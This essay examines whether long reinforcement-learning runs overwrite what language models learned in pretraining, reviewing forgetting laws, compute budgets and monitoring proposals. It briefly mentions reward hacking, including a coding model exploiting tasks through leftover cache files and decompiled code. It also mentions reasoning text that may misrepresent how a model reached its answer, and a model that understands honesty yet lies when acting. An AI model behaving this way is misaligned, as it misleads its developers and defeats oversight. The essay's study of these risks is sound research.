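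Model size may not be the cause of the difference. Larger models also had longer pretraining, and Béthune and colleagues didn't vary the two separately, partly because a full grid of models would have been expensive. A version of the formula that gave all the credit to pretraining, with N replaced by D₁/100, would fit about as well. The main term would then be proportional to

D₂^β / D₁^α

The term still isn't a function of the ratio, because multiplying both token counts by ten leaves R unchanged but multiplies the term by 10^(β − α), which is 0.36 for arXiv papers. A simple power law in the ratio therefore fails under either attribution. The lower learning rates of the two largest models may explain some of the gap between α and β, so the evidence against a ratio is weaker than a result of 12 out of 12 domains might suggest.

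The ratio also depends on whether repeated tokens are counted. The largest dataset has 30 million unique tokens, which is 0.6% of the smallest model's pretraining tokens, but the full training run on that dataset comes to 7.7% with repetitions included.

Whether a model counts as overwritten also depends on how forgetting is measured. In the arXiv experiments, smaller models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress, although the new dataset never exceeded 0.6% of the pretraining tokens. Béthune and colleagues discuss this forgetting in terms of compute. Late in pretraining the loss falls very slowly, so a rise of a few tenths of a nat can take a model back to where it was much earlier. Someone measuring lost compute might call these models mostly overwritten, but their perplexity suggests they could still predict ordinary text fairly well.

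### The ratios researchers have studied

Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 on at most 4.3 million tokens, about two millionths of the 2 trillion used in pretraining. The table compares this ratio with those in other experiments.

| Experiment | Token ratio | Old text in later training |
|---|---|---|
| Kalajdzievski, Llama 2 | 0.000002 | None |
| Béthune and colleagues, 12 domains | 0.000003–0.006 (unique tokens) | 0–5% |
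| Han and colleagues, Korean | 0.00013 | None |
| Gu and colleagues, financial text | 0.1 | Varied |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, German | 0.67 | 0–50% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, SlimPajama | 1 | 0–50% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1.43 | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues, half the weights removed | 0.05–2.5 | All |
| Luo and colleagues, artificial language | Up to 10 (in steps) | None |

The detailed forgetting laws for fine-tuning come from the studies at the top of the table, where the ratios are below 1. Most runs near or above a ratio of 1 replayed old text. A threshold could lie between these two groups without showing up in either.

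The runs in the table don't suggest a common threshold, though. At a learning rate of 0.0003, training on Korean raised the loss on old text by 3.11 nats. The German run without replay had the same peak learning rate and a token ratio 5,000 times higher, but its loss on old text rose by only 1.39 nats. The Korean model was smaller, and its new text had less in common with its old text, but a general overwriting ratio would have to hold across such differences.

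The experiments on longer pretraining are even harder to reconcile with a ratio. Springer and colleagues found that small models forgot more from the same later training when they had been pretrained for longer, even when the longer pretraining lowered the ratio of later tokens to pretraining tokens 32-fold. If the ratio determined forgetting, those models should have forgotten less. The later training was short, however, so longer pretraining might still reduce forgetting when the later training is very long.

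### Two thresholds in an artificial language

Luo and colleagues come closest to measuring thresholds for overwriting. Their network, trained on an artificial language, first stops using the rules omitted from its later training, and much later loses its internal representation of them. The network had 12.6 million weights. Its pretraining lasted a million steps and its later training up to 10 million.

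To test what the second loss means, they returned the network to the full language and measured how long it took to start using the omitted rules again. The language has four levels of rules, from individual tokens up to the overall structure of a sequence. When they did this between the two losses, the network relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new network could learn them. From the latest checkpoint, it relearned only the highest level faster than a new network, and the other three took longer. By this measure, later training had overwritten most of the old knowledge, but not all.

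Across learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.0003, the amount of later training after which the network stopped using the rules varied by a factor of 10, and the amount after which it lost the representation varied by a factor of 100. Pretraining length was the same in every case, so the ratios of later training tokens to pretraining tokens varied by the same factors.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, could make the second loss happen sooner. Its effect builds up over roughly 1/(learning rate × λ) steps, where λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps, a tenth of the length of pretraining. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values delayed the second loss, and a strong enough pull preserved the representation for the whole run, though the network stopped using the omitted rules just as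 quickly. The old representation can therefore survive or be destroyed at the same token ratio, depending on these settings.

One result looks more consistent with a ratio. In two more complex versions of the language, the networks had ten times as much pretraining and kept their representations for longer, as one would expect if the amount of pretraining set the timescale. But the language was also different and the weights had grown larger, and Luo and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't separate these effects.

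### Effective data transferred

The best-known formula for what pretraining is worth during later training answers a different question. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on 24 billion characters of English text and fine-tuned them on Python code. They compared each one with a model of the same size trained only on Python. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the amount of extra Python that the second model would have needed to match the first. It follows

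D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of weights. For English to Python, k is about 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. In one example, a model with 40 million weights learned from 300,000 characters of Python, and its pretraining was worth roughly 1,000 times as much Python as that.

Pretraining matters less as the Python dataset grows, because

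D_T / D_F = k × N^β / D_F^(1 − α)

For the 40-million-weight model, this falls to 1 at about 550 million characters, or 2% of its pretraining text, and for a model ten times as large, at about 1.6 billion characters, or 7%. These percentages are not overwriting ratios, because they change with model size and the formula has no term for the length of pretraining. The formula also fits well only when Python is scarce, so it may not hold at these amounts.

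A more basic limitation is that the formula describes only performance on Python, not how much English the model retained. A model could keep its English long after pretraining had stopped helping it with Python, or lose most of its English while general features from pretraining still helped it write code.

Hernandez and colleagues also found that pretraining can hurt performance. They estimated how much Python a model would need to come within 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited data. Small pretrained models trained on 10 or 100 times that amount still did worse than models trained from scratch. They call this ossification, because the weights seem to lose their ability to adapt. The effects of early training outlasted a very large amount of new data, although that doesn't mean the original abilities survived. They did little tuning of the fine-tuning settings, and they suggest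 that better settings might have fixed the problem.

### Later tests of transfer

Later studies varied the amount of pretraining, which Hernandez and colleagues had kept fixed. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took 15 checkpoints from the pretraining of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. Each one was a starting point for fine-tuning on different amounts of data from five sources, including mathematics papers and the genome of a house cat. The loss on the new data followed

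loss on new data = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps and f the amount of fine-tuning data. G is the transfer gap, the part of the problem that no amount of pretraining would remove. It ranged from 0.17 for the mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopedia of a fictional world, while the exponent α stayed between 0.61 and 0.76. As p grows, the benefit of further pretraining fades smoothly, with no point at which later data take over.

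Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, trained models with 100 million to 2.7 billion weights on a web corpus and then on one of 16 parts of it. In their formula, the two stages contribute to a single term:

A / (D₂^α₁ + c × D₁^α₂)

The formula predicted the loss of models left out of the fit with an average error of 0.012 to 0.023 nats. In the formula, the amount of pretraining stops mattering as D₂ grows without limit. The researchers chose the formula to have this property, so it isn't a finding that later training overwrites old behavior, and ossification suggests that it may not always hold. The two contributions would also be equal at a fixed ratio of D₂ to D₁ only if α₁ and α₂ were the same.

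The formula by Liew and Kato does predict a crossing point, where models with less pretraining overtake those with more on the new text. Setting the effect of D₁ to zero in their formula gives

D₂ = e^(α₃′), where α₃′ = α₁/α₃

This result doesn't give a ratio either, because the crossing comes after a fixed number of later tokens regardless of the amount of pretraining, D₁.

Liew and Kato looked for the crossing by doubling the number of layers in a 15-million-weight model and training it on up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, but the differences between models became too small to distinguish from noise. They found no crossing in a larger model and leave the question open.

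All of these studies measured performance on the new data. Their results help a developer decide whether to reuse a pretrained model, but none of the studies tracked what the model had forgotten.

### The best case for a threshold

None of these works gives evidence for a specific overwriting ratio, but there is a reasonable argument for a value near 1. Suppose a model ends up as a good statistical summary of everything it has read, which is close to what the elasticity theorem assumes. Pretraining and later training should then have equal influence if they contain the same number of tokens. Where they conflict, the model's most probable response would switch from the old one to the new one as R passed 1.

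Even under this assumption, the ratio would differ between behaviors. If examples of an old response make up a share s₁ of pretraining and examples of a conflicting one make up a share s₂ of later training, the two are equally common when

R = s₁ / s₂

If the old response accounts for one in 10,000 pretraining tokens and the new one for one in 10 later tokens, the switch would come at a ratio of 0.001. This may partly explain why a short fine-tuning run can remove refusals while leaving most general knowledge in place.

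The assumption is also doubtful because old and new text don't affect a model equally. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, training on an equal mix of the Pile and SlimPajama didn't raise the loss on the Pile. When the model trained on the same amounts of text one dataset after the other, it lost most of its advantage on the Pile, so the difference came from the order of the text.

Another informal argument counts how many times a model receives feedback instead of counting tokens. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, while in reinforcement learning it may generate about 1,000 tokens before it gets a single score. Reinforcement learning would then need to make up about 99.9% of all training to shape the model as much as pretraining did. Even if the two stages had equal influence at that point, old behavior wouldn't necessarily disappear.

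The essay *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* argues that an hour of computing time spent on reinforcement learning conveys orders of magnitude less information than an hour spent learning to imitate text. One reply points out that reinforcement learning is better targeted. If only one in 1,000 of the bits learned in pretraining concerns abilities people care about, better targeting could offset up to a 1,000-fold difference in information. Any proposed ratio therefore needs to specify its unit, because changing the unit could change the ratio by several orders of magnitude.

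### An experiment that could find one

A good experiment would save checkpoints during one long pretraining run and give each the same long second stage. For example, researchers could pretrain a model with 100 million weights on 128 billion tokens, saving it after 2, 8, 32 and 128 billion, then train each checkpoint on 128 billion tokens of new text, testing it at regular intervals. The ratio of second-stage tokens to pretraining tokens would reach 64 for the first checkpoint and 1 for the last, so the same ratios would occur at very different amounts of training.

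This is a reasonable amount of computing. By the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, training on the 640 billion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, half of what Béthune and colleagues used to pretrain their largest model. Liew and Kato have already trained models on a grid of first-stage and second-stage token counts, including a version with 25% replay. Repeating those runs while also measuring the loss on first-stage text would answer much of the question.

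If the learning rate fell to a low value before some checkpoints and not others, the models would differ in more than how long they were pretrained. Researchers could keep it constant in both stages, then run short decays from selected checkpoints to remove temporary rises in loss. They should also repeat the second stage at several learning rates, with at least two kinds of new text and two model sizes.

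Average loss wouldn't be enough to show whether particular behaviors survived. The pretraining text could include invented facts, an unusual format and a consistent way of handling a certain dilemma, all at known frequencies and absent from the later text. At each test, the researchers would retrain a copy of the model on a few examples of each behavior and compare its learning speed with that of a model that had never seen the behavior. A second control, trained only on the new text, would show how low the loss on the old text can get without any training on it.

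The analysis could begin with a general power law:

forgetting = c × D₂^a × D₁^(−b) × N^(−d)

Forgetting depends on the token ratio alone only if a = b and d = 0. If b is negative, longer pretraining makes the model more fragile, as in the overtraining experiments. Even if forgetting varied smoothly with the ratio, that would not establish a ratio at which old behavior is overwritten. The curves from all four checkpoints would also have to steepen at the same value of R, and that value would have to stay the same for the other learning rates, the other new text and each of the planted behaviors.

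## Extending forgetting laws to large reinforcement-learning budgets

No published forgetting law can predict how a very large reinforcement-learning run will affect the dispositions a model learned from human text. Some people argue that reinforcement learning is too small relative to pretraining to erase human priors, the expectations about how people think and act that a model learns from their writing. Others argue that it now rivals pretraining in size and will erase them. Both arguments require a rule for calculating forgetting from the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining, and experiments have not yet established one.

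### The argument that reinforcement learning is small

The best version of this argument is based on information instead of compute. According to Toby Ord's article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), each token late in pretraining gives the model about 3 bits of new information, while a whole attempt at a pass-or-fail task in reinforcement learning gives at most 1 bit. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens per attempt, the factor is about 3 million.

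Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, used this kind of reasoning in 2026 to argue that language models still get most of their abilities from imitating text. Byrnes roughly estimated that reinforcement learning that took half of all training compute might supply only 0.01% of the information.

Byrnes also measures each stage by how much it raises the chance of success at a task. In an invented example, a random network succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. In bits, the two contributions are

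log₂(0.001 / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322

log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10

The last 10 bits make the model useful, but the first 322 put it within reach of the answer.

The reasoning that models write out before answering is also still mostly readable, even though reinforcement learning usually rewards only the result and nothing forces the text to stay that way. Byrnes takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning hasn't transformed the models. One reply was that readable reasoning can be incomplete or misrepresent how the model reached its answer. That is a fair reason to distrust the text, but a complete transformation would probably be visible in it.

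In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) similarly describes intelligence as coming from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and the other methods of modern AI as mostly harnessing it.

Byrnes doesn't go on to conclude that human priors are safe, and expects more reinforcement learning to dilute the niceness that models get from imitating people. Byrnes argues that if a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning already causes models to pursue rewards in ways their developers didn't want, that is a bad sign for models trained with much more of it.

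### The argument that it now rivals pretraining

The amount of information a model learns is a poor guide to how much it forgets, because it can forget a lot without learning anything. Springer and colleagues raised their models' perplexity just by adding random noise, which contains no useful information, to the weights. Forgetting depends on how far the weights move and in which direction. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that a reinforcement-learning update on a successful attempt raises the probability of every token in it, much as pretraining does with a real text. The weights could then move a similar distance per token in reinforcement learning and pretraining, even though reinforcement learning provides thousands of times less information per token.

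A small amount of information can also matter a great deal. Another commenter observed that knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up space in a model but doesn't affect its alignment. Goals and habits of reasoning might take up very little space, just as a complete reinforcement-learning program fits into about 500 lines of code. The commenter concluded that there is no reasonable bound on how quickly reinforcement learning could dilute a model's niceness. Byrnes agreed that nobody can derive such a bound from first principles, but said there is now at least some empirical evidence.

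*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 to later training, because pretraining loss barely differed between the two models, which were released almost three years apart. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o.

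Limited capacity is another reason for concern. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor compares a model to a storage drive because its weights hold a certain number of bits. If that capacity is already full, a long run that needs more of it for coding has to displace something else. Still, none of this shows that the model would lose human priors in particular. It could improve greatly at programming while its other behavior stayed much the same.

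### How large the budgets are

Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning. The most useful public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* covers three models from 2025:

| Model | Operations in reinforcement learning | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ | Under 0.01% |
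| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10²³ | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ | About 20% |

The shares differ by a factor of more than 2,000, although all three models did well on reasoning tests. Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra needed less reinforcement learning partly because they had first been trained on reasoning written by other models. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning a model received.

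The share can also grow because pretraining shrinks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute in pretraining as afterwards. Newer training methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could cut pretraining to $20 million and keep later training at $2 million, which would raise the ratio of later training to pretraining from 1% to 10%.

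The compute used for later training has also grown very quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, which it had released four months earlier, and Epoch AI thinks this increase almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning. At that pace, reinforcement-learning compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Growth would then have to slow, because reinforcement learning would account for much of the total training compute.

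Cursor's Composer 2.5 has the highest published share of compute devoted to later training. According to *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter article about the release, Cursor's own training used 85% of the model's total compute. The rest presumably went to Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor started with, in which case Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot (85/15). Cursor's share includes continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, but gives no token count.

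The largest labs have disclosed less about the split. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, but this total doesn't show the share of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how labs allocate their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives two of Anthropic's figures, 6% of research compute for safety work and 12% for research done by AI, but these categories don't separate the stages of training. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, guesses about the share of reinforcement learning in leading models ranged from about 20% to more than 50%.

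Company-wide spending also wouldn't show how much reinforcement learning a released model received. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that the runs behind released models made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's over roughly the following year. Much of the rest went to experiments and generating data. A lab could spend most of its research budget on reinforcement-learning experiments that don't change the weights of the model it releases.

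Pretraining is changing at the same time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Better data or methods could explain the faster fall without any increase in tokens. Even so, a comparison that assumes pretraining stayed the same while reinforcement learning caught up probably uses an outdated figure for pretraining.

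### From compute to trained tokens

Forgetting laws express the amount of training in tokens or steps, so applying them to a compute budget requires converting it to those units. By the standard approximation, a model with N weights takes 2N operations to process a token and another 4N to calculate how the weights should change, so pretraining takes 6N operations per token. Reinforcement learning takes 8N, because the model generates each token (2N) before training on it (6N).

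Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and its developers pretrained it on 10 trillion tokens. That took

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

The same number of operations in reinforcement learning would cover

6 × 10²⁴ / (8 × 10¹¹) = 7.5 trillion tokens

Equal compute thus gives three-quarters as many trained tokens. For DeepSeek-R1, a compute ratio of 20% becomes a token ratio of about 15%.

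This assumes that the model trains on everything it generates. Developers often discard attempts, for example when every attempt at a task gets the same score. If the model trains on only a fraction f of the tokens it generates, each trained token takes 6N + 2N/f operations. Reading long outputs from software tools adds compute without adding trained tokens.

If the budget is measured in money or processor time instead of operations, hardware efficiency matters. Processors spend more time waiting during reinforcement learning, largely because the model generates text one token at a time. Epoch AI assumes that processors reach 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a processor performs half as many operations in an hour of reinforcement learning as in an hour of pretraining. The table applies this to the same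 example.

| Share of generated tokens used for training | Operations per trained token | Trained tokens for equal operations | Trained tokens for equal processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8N | 7.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| 50% | 10N | 6.0 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| 25% | 14N | 4.3 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| 10% | 26N | 2.3 trillion | 1.2 trillion |

The last column is the least certain. In an appendix, Epoch AI uses a range of 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning, which would reduce its top figure from 3.8 trillion to about 1.7 trillion.

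If all of Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 had been reinforcement learning and the model had trained on every token, a ratio of 5.7 in operations would mean a token ratio of about 4.3. If Cursor had discarded 90% of the tokens, the token ratio would still be 1.3. The experiments on forgetting in language models without replay used ordinary text and stop at a token ratio of 1. Composer 2.5, which is widely used, may therefore already be outside the range that researchers have studied.

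### Does a law for supervised training cover reinforcement learning?

Béthune and colleagues, Kalajdzievski, and Wang and colleagues fitted their laws to models that learned from fixed text. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which usually causes less forgetting for the same gain on the new task. A law fitted to fixed text would then overestimate forgetting.

One could reply that an overestimate is still useful, because if even the supervised law predicted little forgetting, reinforcement learning should be safe. Supervised training and reinforcement learning also overlap in practice. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor sometimes inserted a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point where the model had made a mistake. It then trained the model to match, without the hint, the predictions it had made with the hint. This gives the model a target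 at every token, as supervised training does, but the target comes from the model itself.

The supervised law may not be a reliable upper limit on forgetting in a long reinforcement-learning run, though. Forgetting levels off in the law by Wang and colleagues because a fixed corpus pulls the model toward one set of probabilities. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed target, because its data depend on the current model. A habit that happens to earn reward appears in more attempts, and the next updates strengthen it further.

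Developers also change the rewards during a run. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team added rewards when such behaviors appeared. A law fitted to the first half of a run like this might not describe the second half, even if it held for reinforcement learning in general.

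### Which quantity goes into the formula?

The law by Béthune and colleagues uses the number of unique tokens in a dataset, which has no obvious equivalent in reinforcement learning. Composer 2 never trained on the same prompt twice, and every attempt at a task is a new text, but the model generates all of those texts itself.

Consider a hypothetical run with 1 billion prompt tokens and 2 trillion generated tokens. With the exponent of 0.30 for arXiv papers, counting the generated tokens instead of the prompt tokens multiplies predicted forgetting by 2,000^0.30, or about 10. Nothing in the formula favors one count over the other. The law also has no term for the learning rate, which was much lower in K2-Horizon's reinforcement learning than in its pretraining.

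The best alternative to counting tokens is to measure how much the model has changed, for example with the divergence in the KL forgetting law or the summed learning rate. But developers can measure the divergence only after a run has started.

Measuring divergence gets harder as the model moves further. Developers estimate it from text that the trained model has written. For each token they calculate r, the probability that the reference model gives it divided by the probability that the trained model gives it. Two common estimates are

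−ln r

(r − 1) − ln r

Both estimates give the right divergence on average, and the longer one varies less when the models are similar. But if the trained model writes a token to which it gives a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives 0.9, r is 900, and that token contributes −6.8 to the simpler estimate and 892 to the longer one. Cursor chose the simpler estimate for Composer 2 because the longer one becomes extremely noisy when the models differ a lot. Anyone plotting forgetting against divergence over a long run would face the same problem at large divergences, which matter most.

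### Can the law stretch that far?

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. The largest fine-tuning dataset used by Béthune and colleagues had 30 million tokens, so applying their law would mean extrapolating it by a factor of about 67,000, which makes small errors large.

For their largest model, their formula for arXiv papers gives 0.049 nats for the data-dependent part of the rise at 30 million tokens. The table extends this estimate to 2 trillion tokens using the published exponent and two slightly different ones.

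| Exponent β | Rise at 2 trillion tokens | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 nats | 2.2 times as high |
| 0.30 | 1.4 nats | 3.9 times as high |
| 0.35 | 2.4 nats | 11 times as high |

These figures also depend on the curve remaining a power law. If forgetting levels off, as it does in two of the three fitted laws, the true value could be much lower than any of these figures.

Smooth laws in deep learning can hold well beyond the data used to fit them. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller pretraining runs, and Béthune and colleagues also extrapolated accurately, though over a much shorter range. But researchers had already tested pretraining laws over many orders of magnitude, using much the same method throughout.

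Reinforcement learning has no comparable set of public scaling results, even for the tasks it is meant to improve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines one of the few available, a chart in which 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis. In another study, performance improved more than twice as fast with compute under one algorithm as under the widely used GRPO, so the choice of algorithm could also change how fast forgetting grows with compute.

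The longest run in the forgetting experiments, on logic puzzles, is still well short of a large reinforcement-learning budget. DeepSeek-R1 generated roughly 170 times as many tokens as that run did in its first 5,500 steps.

### Does loss on old text track dispositions?

Even a perfect law for how reinforcement learning changes the loss on pretraining text might not show what happened to the model's values.

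Published loss figures describe models before reinforcement learning, so they can't show its effects. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about using pretraining loss to set limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on that index and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The scores are imprecise because they come from different test settings, but models with similar pretraining can clearly end up very different.

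Measuring a model's loss on human writing again after reinforcement learning would be more informative. The best argument for relying on this measurement is that human dispositions show up almost everywhere in that writing, so a model needs to expect them. Byrnes gives the example of a pretrained model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, which is already a little like pursuing a goal. If a model no longer understood what people want and do, its loss should rise noticeably.

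But a model can understand a disposition without having it. For example, it can predict that an honest character will confess and still lie when it acts as an agent itself. In the artificial-language experiments by Luo and colleagues, networks could still use rules to predict text long after they had stopped following them in their own output. Low loss on old text is therefore good evidence that a model still understands human behavior, but much weaker evidence that it will behave that way.

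New habits can appear without changing the loss. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on tasks that required rebuilding features deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. The developers discovered this by monitoring the run with AI agents. A model could learn to exploit its tasks this way and still predict ordinary web pages as well as before.

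A high loss can also be misleading, because reinforcement learning might make a model write in an unusual style whatever the prompt. This would raise its loss on web pages without changing its values.

### What developers could measure during a run

Developers can test a model as it trains instead of predicting how the run will end from experiments a thousand times smaller. Some already do this for the abilities they want. Cursor tracked Composer 2's average score on held-out coding tasks and its best score over several attempts. Both rose throughout the run, unlike in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, where models stopped finding some of the solutions they had found before. Developers could also track abilities and dispositions that the run isn't meant to change.

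A useful schedule would test checkpoints after about 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the planned training. At each one, developers could measure:

- the loss on varied old text, including subjects that the reinforcement learning never touches;
- the divergence from the original pretrained model on ordinary prompts, even if the training penalty uses a more recent reference model;
- the share of answers that went from right to wrong, compared with the share that changes when the same model takes the test twice;
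- choices in dilemmas and in realistic agent tasks, with and without written reasoning;
- how quickly a copy of the model relearns any behavior that seems to have disappeared.

The tests of behavior need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 97%, developers would need about 760 harmful requests at each checkpoint. That is a lot of responses to grade, but they would contain very few tokens compared with the trillions a large run may generate.

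OpenAI has already measured the loss of 13 pretrained models on one fixed set of text, and it could begin by running the finished versions of those models on the same set. That text comes from OpenAI's own code, which is close to what reinforcement learning trains, so a second set of unrelated writing would be a better test of forgetting.

Developers could also record the quantities needed to fit a better law: tokens generated, tokens used for training, the learning rate at every step and how far the weights have moved. They could fit a curve to the first 10% of the run, publish its forecast for 30%, and measure the error when the run gets there. Extending a curve threefold and checking the result is much safer than extending it 67,000-fold. If the forecast failed, or if a disposition changed faster than expected, they could go back to an earlier checkpoint, add replay or lower the learning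 rate before continuing.

A controlled experiment could show whether the amount of pretraining affects forgetting. In a similar experiment for another purpose, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. Lower loss before reinforcement learning predicted higher reward. Repeating this with different amounts of general pretraining, a much longer reinforcement-learning stage and measurements of old behavior would directly test the assumptions behind both arguments.
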